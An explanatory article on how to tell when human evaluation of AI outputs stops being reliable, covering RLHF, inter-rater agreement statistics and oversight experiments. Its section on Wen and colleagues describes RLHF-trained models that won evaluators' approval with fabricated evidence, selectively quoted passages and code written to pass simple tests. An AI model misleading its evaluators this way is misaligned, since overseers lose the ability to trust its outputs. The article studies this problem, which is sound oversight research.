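# Signs that human evaluation of AI outputs has stopped being reliable

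## What does it mean for human evaluation to stop being reliable?

Human evaluation means having people judge the outputs of AI systems. An evaluator (called a rater or annotator in some papers) reads an answer, a translation, a summary or a piece of code and decides whether it is correct, how good it is, or which of two versions is better. Developers use these judgments to train and rank models, and consult them before a release. People who read a chatbot's answer and act on it have also judged it.

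Human evaluation relies on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of models that help people review code, says that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) have already passed the point where typical people can consistently evaluate them without help. Testing this broad claim requires some idea of what it would mean for human evaluation to fail and how anyone would notice.

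### What depends on the verdicts

The most direct use of human evaluation is in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three processes. Developers collect feedback, often by showing evaluators two responses and asking which they prefer. They then fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those preferences and can score any new response. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its responses score highly. Casper and colleagues point out that because the reward model learns only from human approval, not from the truth, training can favour outputs that merely look good to evaluators.

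RLHF no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in early 2023. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in September 2026, describes it as one of several components, alongside methods in which a program checks the answer. AI models also supply many of the preferences that once came from people. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, a set of course slides by Lambert, estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

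Human evaluation is also used to rank models. Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, reported in June 2026 that it had gathered more than 82 million votes. A year earlier the company, then called LMArena, claimed that these votes had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. The company has an interest in making this claim because it sells evaluation services, but developers do test unreleased models on the site under codenames, so they can see the votes before deciding what to release.

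In everyday use, the user is often the only evaluator. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, observes that people turn to AI for work they could not comfortably do themselves, such as understanding complex documents or solving hard mathematical problems. This makes it hard for them to check the result. Huyen mentions lawyers who submitted evidence that an AI system had made up, and Air Canada, which had to pay damages after its chatbot gave a passenger false information.

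### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

In ordinary speech, a reliable judge is one whom others can trust. Measurement theory splits that into two properties, reliability and validity. Judgments are reliable if they agree when repeated, whether by the same evaluator a week later or by a different evaluator on the same output. They are valid if they are right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. A thermometer that fluctuates at random is unreliable and so cannot be accurate in any useful sense. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction by treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

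The Stanford chapter also gives reliability a number. Scores vary because the models differ in quality, because some questions are harder than others, because some evaluators are stricter than others, and partly by chance. Reliability is the share of that variation which comes from the models:

reliability = variance from real differences between models ÷ total variance

Suppose that differences between models contribute a variance of 4 and everything else contributes 1. Reliability is then 4/5, or 0.8. If next year's models are closer in quality and their differences contribute only 0.25, reliability drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the evaluators have not changed. A fall in reliability is therefore a reason to check the evaluators, but it does not prove that they have become worse.

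To measure validity, researchers compare evaluators' verdicts with gold labels, the verdicts they treat as correct. A gold label can come from a test, a proof, or careful experts without a time limit. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judge correct (some papers call it the false positive rate). The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that they judge wrong. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the gold labels, so it depends on both rates and on how many of the outputs are right. In the invented example below, the same evaluators judge 100 outputs from an older system and 100 from a newer and better one.

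| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 50 | 90 |
| Right outputs that evaluators accept | 45 | 81 |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accept | 10 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 84% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 70% |

The evaluators' accuracy has barely changed, but they used to catch four in five wrong outputs and now catch three in ten. Overall accuracy barely reflects this drop because wrong outputs have become rare. Someone who accepted all 100 of the newer system's outputs without reading them would be 90% accurate, six percentage points higher than the evaluators who read them.

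Users of the accepted outputs are still better off, because 7 in 88 are wrong (8%), down from 10 in 55 (18%). That improvement comes from the system, and the evaluators contribute much less than before. Their smaller contribution matters most where a single accepted error does serious harm, or where training rewards the errors that get through.

### Noise, bias and insensitivity

A false acceptance rate of 70% could come about in quite different ways, and each should leave different traces.

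Evaluators may be guessing because the material is too hard for them, because they are tired, or because they are paid per item and hurry. If so, different evaluators should disagree at close to the rate that chance predicts, the same evaluator should reverse earlier verdicts on repeated items, and a ranking of models should change order when someone repeats the evaluation. This noise is fairly harmless as long as the judgments still contain some signal, because averaging removes it. If 25 evaluators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 85% of the time, but adding evaluators doesn't help if each is right only half the time.

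Bias is different because the evaluators share a wrong criterion, such as favouring the longer response or the one that flatters the person asking. Lambert warns that such biases pass easily from preference data into the finished model. Inappropriate deference may be another, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that it becomes more likely when evaluators believe that a system knows more than they do. Biased evaluators agree with one another and with their own past verdicts, so they pass consistency checks. Adding evaluators makes matters worse. If each of 25 evaluators is right only 40% of the time on some class of outputs, their majority verdict is right about 15% of the time.

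The Stanford chapter states the general rule that reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias. Finding that bias requires either evidence from outside the group of evaluators, such as a test result or a specialist's verdict, or a correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and a feature that should not decide them, such as length.

Lambert's slides repeat a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback: human preference data are high in noise and low in bias. More evaluators would average out most of the noise. But the rule compares people with AI judges, and people can be less biased than a model and still share a preference for length and flattery, which adding evaluators would not correct.

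Evaluators may also be insensitive, meaning they cannot see the remaining differences between outputs. Even careful evaluators with a sound criterion can miss differences that they lack the knowledge to recognize or that the task doesn't let them inspect. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional renderings of the scene. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards it, because the viewers couldn't tell the difference from that angle.

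Automatic tests also become less informative when models outgrow them. In the Stanford chapter, the information that a right-or-wrong question gives about a model is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers correctly. This is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.01 at P = 0.99, so it takes about 25 of the easier questions to learn as much as from one question at P = 0.5. Similarly, when evaluators accept 99% of every system's outputs, each judgment reveals little about the system.

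The signs of insensitivity depend on the question evaluators are asked. If they mark each output as acceptable or not, they accept nearly everything and their raw agreement is high. If they compare two outputs, they choose more or less at random, and agreement falls just as it does with noise. In a ranking, the best systems bunch together and swap places.

Evaluators who can't tell two systems apart produce the same results as evaluators comparing two equally good systems. Clinical researchers face this problem in trials meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, because a trial too crude to detect any difference will appear to succeed. They call a trial's ability to detect such differences assay sensitivity. Researchers who use human evaluation should likewise check that evaluators notice a difference already known to exist before trusting a finding of no difference.

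### Why nobody can simply count the errors

Gold labels would settle most questions about whether human evaluation is reliable, and they are available for some tasks. Huyen recommends testing functional correctness wherever a task allows it, which means checking whether the output does its job, for instance by running generated code against tests. Essays and strategic advice have no such test, so people supply the gold labels. The error rate, meaning how often human verdicts differ from the gold labels, then loses its meaning, because comparing one person's verdict with another's measures disagreement, and a mistake that everybody makes is recorded as a correct answer.

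Researchers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, face the same obstacle. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it is hard to verify whether an oversight method works because, by definition, people struggle to evaluate the tasks that need it.

 

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) go further and assume that human feedback becomes increasingly unreliable as AI systems grow more capable. This is plausible, but hard to confirm or refute without gold labels.

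Using AI judges instead does not remove the difficulty. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly validated such judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ones. That argument works only if the human scores are valid, which Chehbouni and colleagues doubt, citing vague instructions to annotators and criteria that are undefined or differ between studies.

One way round the problem is to run experiments on tasks where human specialists succeed but unaided people and current AI systems fail, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) propose in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The specialists provide the gold labels, so researchers can count the other people's errors directly. This design works only while specialists outperform the AI systems, and Huyen argues that experts are already no longer the standard for certain tasks.

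Economists have longer experience of measuring things without a right answer to check against. In stated-preference surveys, they ask people what they would pay for goods that have no market price. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes how they test whether the answers stay consistent when the questions are repeated, change as economic theory predicts, and match real payments where any exist. Human verdicts on AI outputs allow similar tests. Competent evaluators' verdicts should show certain patterns, and a missing pattern is a reason to suspect the verdicts, even if nobody can say which ones are wrong. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists checks already in use, including measures of agreement, calibration of raters against reference material, and analysis of ranking stability. Agreement and stability are tests of consistency, so evaluators who share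 a bias can pass both.

### Leading and lagging signals

Indirect signs also differ in how early people can see them. The Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011), a briefing note on industrial safety management, defines leading indicators as signs of how adequate an organisation's risk controls are before a problem occurs, and lagging indicators as evidence of how the controls performed once one does. Applied to human evaluation, a leading sign is one that people can see before anyone relies on bad outputs, and a lagging sign is one they can see only afterwards.

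Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, quotes the Baker panel, which reviewed safety at BP's refineries and concluded that reliance on lagging indicators had impaired BP's ability to detect deterioration. He also insists that the timing of an indicator is a separate question from which hazard it measures. Figures on injuries to individual workers do not measure the risk of an explosion, however early they arrive. Similarly, agreement between evaluators is available early, but it measures consistency rather than correctness.

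Several signs can be used in place of the missing error rate. Agreement between raters is the easiest to compute, though it can also fall because an item has more than one defensible answer. A gap between the ratings of experts and those of crowd raters, who have no professional training in the subject, may mean that the crowd is missing something or that the two groups want different things. Evaluators may lose the ability to rank the best systems. This problem arose early in machine translation, when developers claimed human parity, meaning that people rated a system's output no worse than a professional's. Evaluations may also take longer as errors become harder to find.

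The perception gap is the difference between the benefit users say AI gave them and the benefit researchers measure. The overturn rate is the share of earlier human verdicts, including those in answer keys, that a better check later reverses. The escape rate is the share of all discovered errors that were found after release. An organisation can also plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the material under review and count how many its evaluators catch.

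## How do evaluators fail when the right answer is known?

When gold labels are available, researchers can count evaluators' mistakes directly. They can also check whether a developer without those labels would have noticed a problem from the evaluators' approval rates and confidence. The best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compared people's verdicts on the outputs of two models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. It is now mainly of historical interest because its models were small even by the standards of the time.

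### Verdicts before and after training

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had decided which answer was correct. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

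Wen and colleagues recruited 45 people to judge question answering and 20 to judge programs, then dropped the weakest after a practice round, leaving 35 and ten. The 35 question-answering evaluators came from the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per answer, too little to read it closely. The ten program evaluators were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

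For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to predict people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments, and the general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. They based this rule on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

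| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

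In all three cases, evaluators approved more outputs after training, but barely more of the outputs were correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a harder mix of questions cannot explain why the rate rose. The evaluators also tried at least as hard after training. They used the full three minutes on question answering both before and after, and on programming they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

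The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance. About half of the model's answers were correct, so random verdicts would have been wrong about half the time. The evaluators must have been responding to something misleading, which looks more like a shared bias than noise.

### What made wrong outputs convincing

Before RLHF, many of the model's wrong answers were easy to catch. An argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. In one example about open-access publishing, the model made up a passage full of economic statistics, and the evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. In other cases the model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even evaluators who checked the source had difficulty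 rejecting the argument.

Wrong programs were also harder to catch after RLHF. Before it, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward they could pass all three to five. On one problem, the later program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%, yet only the earlier program failed the evaluator's own tests. The later programs were also harder to read because they had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on their tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators tend to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

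Wen and colleagues tested whether the imperfect rewards were responsible by training models directly on the gold labels. Correctness then improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here the probe did little better than guessing.

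### Was the training realistic?

The experiment is better evidence that people can be fooled than that ordinary RLHF teaches models to fool them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs could explain much of the result.

The most serious problems concern question answering. According to Chandna and colleagues, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the passage. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, because the code cut off the rest. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, it judged that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained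 enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can still learn to argue persuasively, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model (Llama 3.1) and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original set-up had left it at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the older model or its prompting as well as on the missing text.

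Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also work with limited information, and that the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that the 2024 paper doesn't mention this choice and that the earlier judges had other aids. Wen and colleagues' argument is somewhat convincing for the reward model, because a person with three minutes and a long passage also has to judge largely from the argument presented. It is less convincing for the model being trained, because a developer would normally want that model to read the text before answering questions about it.

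The programming task has milder versions of the same problem. The experiment's code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The reward is also a reason for caution, because a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will probably learn to pass simple tests, which are the kind evaluators write. Wen and colleagues defend this reward by showing that its correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation among those verdicts (0.63). A reward model trained on the same people's verdicts might have taught the model to do much the same thing, but the experiment didn't test that.

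Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or test the task-specific reward. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment provides little evidence about how often standard training on annotators' feedback has this effect. The evaluators' error rates are still informative. People with the passage in front of them accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers written after RLHF, and bugs in the training don't explain that, though they may explain why the model wrote such answers.

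### Later experiments

More recent studies have used unmodified commercial models and compared people's judgments with gold labels. Several also find high rates of false acceptance.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated condition. Half of the assertions were wrong, meaning they would raise an error on at least one correct result. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of about 51%. They spent 45 to 60 minutes on ten assertions, so a rate this high can occur without the tight time limits in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

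Kaufman and colleagues give an example of how easy such errors are to miss. An assertion is supposed to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. It should avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal values, so it ignores duplicates. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they worked. They often compared the parts of an assertion directly with the function's written description, which helps explain why they missed some logical errors.

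These assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now old models. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a similar problem among students who judged GPT, Claude and Gemini answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions for which no model matched the official solution, students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgments. This figure is less certain than Kaufman and colleagues' figure because an AI model compared the answers with the official solutions. The students were also asked which model was right, which may have led them to assume that one of the models was correct.

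*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants who were not experts in the subject chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read the model's arguments and chose again. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change meaningfully, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. The adviser was assigned the false statement as often as the true one, so someone who always believed it would be right half the time.

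When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they still got more than two in five questions wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 after a debate, while AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

People usually consult systems that are right more often than Carro's adviser, and the best policy may then be to accept the system's answer. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their final answers were 71% correct, compared with 75% for the model alone. On average they moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less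 than when it was right.

Earlier work by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, since people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests that some of this advantage came from participants answering questions themselves when they already knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, and it does not require them to spot the model's errors.

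Mathematical proofs are an exception to this pattern. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 proofs written by AI models. Human evaluators judged 43% of the proofs to be correct. Human accuracy on these proofs was 90.4%, compared with 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best AI judges. Humans may do well here because a proof sets out its reasoning for the reader to check. But the labels treated as correct also come from human graders, so the 90.4% figure doesn't account for mistakes that the graders share.

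People still accept many wrong outputs from some newer models, at least when judging outputs outside their own field. It is still unclear whether training newer models on human approval makes the problem worse, because none of these later experiments compared the same model before and after such training.

### Why approval and confidence gave no warning

Approval is easy for developers to track, but it rises both when outputs improve and when wrong outputs become more convincing. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are right, and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 40 + 20 = 60 outputs. If they start approving 64% of the wrong ones and nothing else changes, they approve 40 + 32 = 72. If instead the system improves so that 80 outputs are right, and the original approval rates hold, they approve 64 + 8 = 72. The totals are the same, but 32 of the approved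 outputs are wrong in the first case and only 8 in the second.

A developer would need gold labels or known errors planted in the material to tell these cases apart. Developers often check a few examples themselves, but Wen and colleagues point out that developers may be misled in the same way as other human evaluators.

Evaluators who are out of their depth don't always feel less sure. The programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or wrong. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, evaluators approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. In the programming task, the extra wrong approvals came mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew the problems were hard.

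The programming figures are harder to interpret because the payments encouraged people to overstate their confidence. A verdict given with 100% confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, more than twice the payment for "unsure". The same payments applied before and after RLHF, so they distort the overall level of confidence more than the change between the two.

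Trying to learn more about an output can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Kaufman and colleagues found that explanatory comments gave programmers no overall benefit. Programmers who read poor comments were less accurate than those who read good ones, but more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

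Explanations can mislead AI judges too. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), weaker models accepted more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning behind them. Stronger models made this mistake much less often, though they sometimes rejected correct answers after reading the reasoning.

Carro and colleagues found that the judgments people made with high confidence after a debate were more reliable, so confidence can still be informative. However, those participants had read arguments for and against each statement, which evaluators of a single output usually have not.

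## How much does agreement between raters say about their accuracy?

Agreement between evaluators is almost as easy to track as their approval or confidence. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) explains that agreement is appealing because a team can calculate it for any labelling task with at least two verdicts per item, even without gold labels. Many teams then treat it as a stand-in for the truth. Agreement does indicate accuracy under certain conditions, but these tend to fail as AI systems improve.

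### From agreement to accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It overstates their consistency, because two people who guessed would also agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected from luck alone:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

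The expected agreement is what the two evaluators would reach if each kept the same overall share of "faulty" verdicts but assigned them at random. If both call half the items faulty, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of them. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose that half of the items are faulty and that each evaluator judges any item correctly with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and each calls half of the items faulty, so:

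observed agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

kappa = (p² + (1 − p)² − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = (2p − 1)²

A kappa of 0.64 then implies that the evaluators are right 90% of the time, and a kappa of 0.25 implies 75%. But because squaring removes the sign, evaluators who are right only 10% of the time also have a kappa of 0.64. If the evaluators differ in skill, a kappa of 0.25 could also come from one who is always right and another who is right 62.5% of the time.

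Researchers often describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces the scale with a warning that it is only a guide.

Cohen's kappa applies to two evaluators who judge the same items. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that Krippendorff's alpha is useful when some verdicts are missing or when evaluators use a graded scale, on which 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With any of these measures, the equation still assumes that faulty and sound items are equally common and that the evaluators make their mistakes independently.

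### When faulty outputs become rare

Kappa can fall simply because a model has improved. Suppose each evaluator flags 90% of faulty outputs (sensitivity) and accepts 90% of sound ones (specificity). If 500 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, kappa is 0.64. If a better model produces only 50 faulty outputs in 1,000, each evaluator flags 45 of those and mistakenly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones, for 140 flags in total. Observed agreement is still 82%, but the agreement expected by chance has risen from 50% to 0.14² + 0.86², or about 76%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.25.

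Anyone who applied the equation for balanced items would conclude that the evaluators' accuracy had dropped from 90% to 75%, although it hasn't changed. In *Inter-Rater Reliability*, Gwet (2002) calculated kappa and AC1, an alternative coefficient he devised, for evaluators with these error rates across the whole range of prevalence, which here means the share of outputs that are faulty. The last column in this table follows from the same error rates.

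| Faulty outputs | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 69% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 32% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 8% |

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in medical statistics in 1990, as one of two paradoxes of kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with two sets of 100 items. Raters agree on 85 items in each set, but kappa is 0.70 when both categories are about equally common and 0.32 when one dominates.

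The same thing happens in current AI research. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave the same label to 84% of items, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Prevalence can also reverse a conclusion about which models' outputs are hard to judge. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a study of idioms and proverbs, two native speakers of Persian labelled outputs from six models as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed most often on the outputs of Qwen3-235B, at 94%, compared with 91.5% for GPT-4.1. But by kappa, Qwen3-235B had the lowest agreement of the six (0.58) and GPT-4.1 the highest (0.84). *FFE-Hallu* concludes that stronger models produce more borderline cases, on which people disagree. Working backwards from these figures, the agreement expected by chance was about 86% for Qwen3-235B and 47% for GPT-4.1, so nearly all of the Qwen outputs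 must have received the same label. That accounts for the gap between the two measures even if the outputs were equally hard to judge.

Labels can also be lopsided because a model is poor, as with Qwen3-235B, which was one of the models that hallucinated more. If a model improves from nearly always wrong to nearly always right while evaluators' skill stays constant, kappa should rise until about half of the outputs are faulty and then fall.

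Gwet proposes replacing kappa with AC1, which calculates expected agreement differently and stays high when one category dominates. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) suggest in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that AC1 might always be the appropriate choice. That would be a poor rule for assessing evaluators who are supposed to catch errors. Two evaluators who never read the outputs and each flag a random 5% of them would agree on about 90% of items. Their kappa would be 0, correctly showing that they agree no more often than expected by chance, but their AC1 would be about 0.90.

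Shankar and Bangdiwala include a similar case. Two raters both say yes to 90 of 100 items. Each says no to five of the other ten, but they never say no to the same item. If "no" means that an output is faulty, the two evaluators have not agreed on any fault. Kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89.

The fall in kappa therefore partly reflects a real drop in reliability. When only 5% of outputs are faulty, two-thirds of the flags raised by these 90%-accurate evaluators are false alarms, and a second evaluator would confirm only about a third of all flags. Individual flags are less trustworthy because fewer outputs are faulty, just as reliability falls when the models in a ranking become more alike. Neither coefficient measures the evaluators' skill alone.

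In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), annotators checked whether citations supported the statements attached to them. On one dataset, Fleiss' kappa was −0.07 and AC1 was 0.85, and the paper attributes the low kappa to imbalance and calls the agreement genuine. Annotators who flagged a few citations at random could also produce those two numbers. However, the researchers had corrupted some of the citations, so they could compare each annotator's verdicts with known labels. The annotators generally accepted the original citations and rejected the corrupted ones, which is much better evidence of skill than AC1.

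### When evaluators make the same mistakes

Kappa can also stay the same while accuracy falls sharply. This happens when evaluators switch from judging correctness to judging something they can all see.

Suppose two evaluators judge 100 outputs, of which 40 are wrong and 60 are right. At first, each has a 90% chance of judging any given output correctly, and their errors are independent. Later, both judge by polish instead. All 40 wrong outputs and 30 of the right ones look polished, and the other 30 look rough. Each evaluator now marks polished outputs as wrong 10% of the time and rough ones 90% of the time.

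| | Judging correctness | Judging polish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on 40 wrong, polished outputs | 36 | 4 |
| Correct verdicts on 30 right, polished outputs | 27 | 27 |
| Correct verdicts on 30 right, rough outputs | 27 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 34% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Kappa would fall by 0.03, which is well within sampling error in most studies, and AC1 would rise slightly, from 0.65 to 0.67. As with any shared bias, adding evaluators would lower accuracy, and the majority verdict of a large panel would be only 30% accurate.

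The example is invented and extreme, but it resembles the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which persuasive arguments pushed evaluators' accuracy below chance. Most shared errors will be milder. Two evaluators who are each right 75% of the time on balanced items have a kappa of 0.25 if their errors are independent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it is 1. Between these two cases, kappa rises as their errors overlap more than chance would produce.

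Evaluators can also produce the same pattern when they don't know the answer and choose the usual one. Zec and colleagues asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials by design. Most trials had a parallel design, in which separate groups of patients receive different treatments over the same period. The evaluators agreed 72% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.23. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the parallel one. Here the low kappa was a better warning than the high AC1, although Zec and colleagues prefer AC1.

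Something similar may happen when people check AI systems for errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, first-pass annotators mostly agreed that sections of the answers contained no error. The medical experts and fact checkers who adjudicated more often agreed that there was one. This contrast shows that agreement within a group can't establish which group is right. It doesn't prove that the first annotators missed errors, because the groups judged different sets of sections. Krippendorff's alpha was low for all three groups despite moderate to high raw agreement, so the study treats the adjudicators' verdicts as another perspective rather than the final truth.

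### When the outputs are close in quality

Evaluators often choose the better of two outputs instead of marking one as right or wrong. These comparisons largely avoid the problem of prevalence, because the better output comes first about half the time if the order is random. The equation for balanced items then applies, with p as the chance that an evaluator picks the better output. But p now depends on how much the two outputs differ in quality.

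Suppose each evaluator perceives the difference in quality with random error that follows a bell curve. If the difference is large enough for evaluators to pick the better output 90% of the time, kappa is 0.64. If the difference is half as large, the same evaluators pick the better output about 74% of the time, and kappa falls to about 0.23. Developers who always compare their newest model with its closest rival should expect low agreement for this reason alone.

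The paper that introduced Meta's *Llama 2* language models (2023) reports unusually full data on agreement between raters. In its final evaluation, three annotators independently compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale, over about 4,000 prompts. Agreement, measured with a version of Gwet's coefficient for graded scales (AC2), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models were being compared. It was lower when the models had similar win rates. For instance, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. Agreement was higher when one model was clearly better, as in the comparison between a smaller Llama 2 model and Falcon-40b-instruct.

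The paper also shows how verdicts changed as a model improved. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and used them to train successive versions of the model, which then supplied responses for later batches. Annotators chose the better response and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The share in that last category rose sharply over time, while the share marked significantly better shrank.

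Meta's explanation is that annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses. That is plausible, but other things changed at the same time. Meta recruited more annotators and asked annotators to move from simple prompts to harder ones, and the average length of an example almost doubled, from 547 to 1,008 tokens. The "unsure" label also doesn't distinguish equally good responses from ones whose differences annotators could no longer see.

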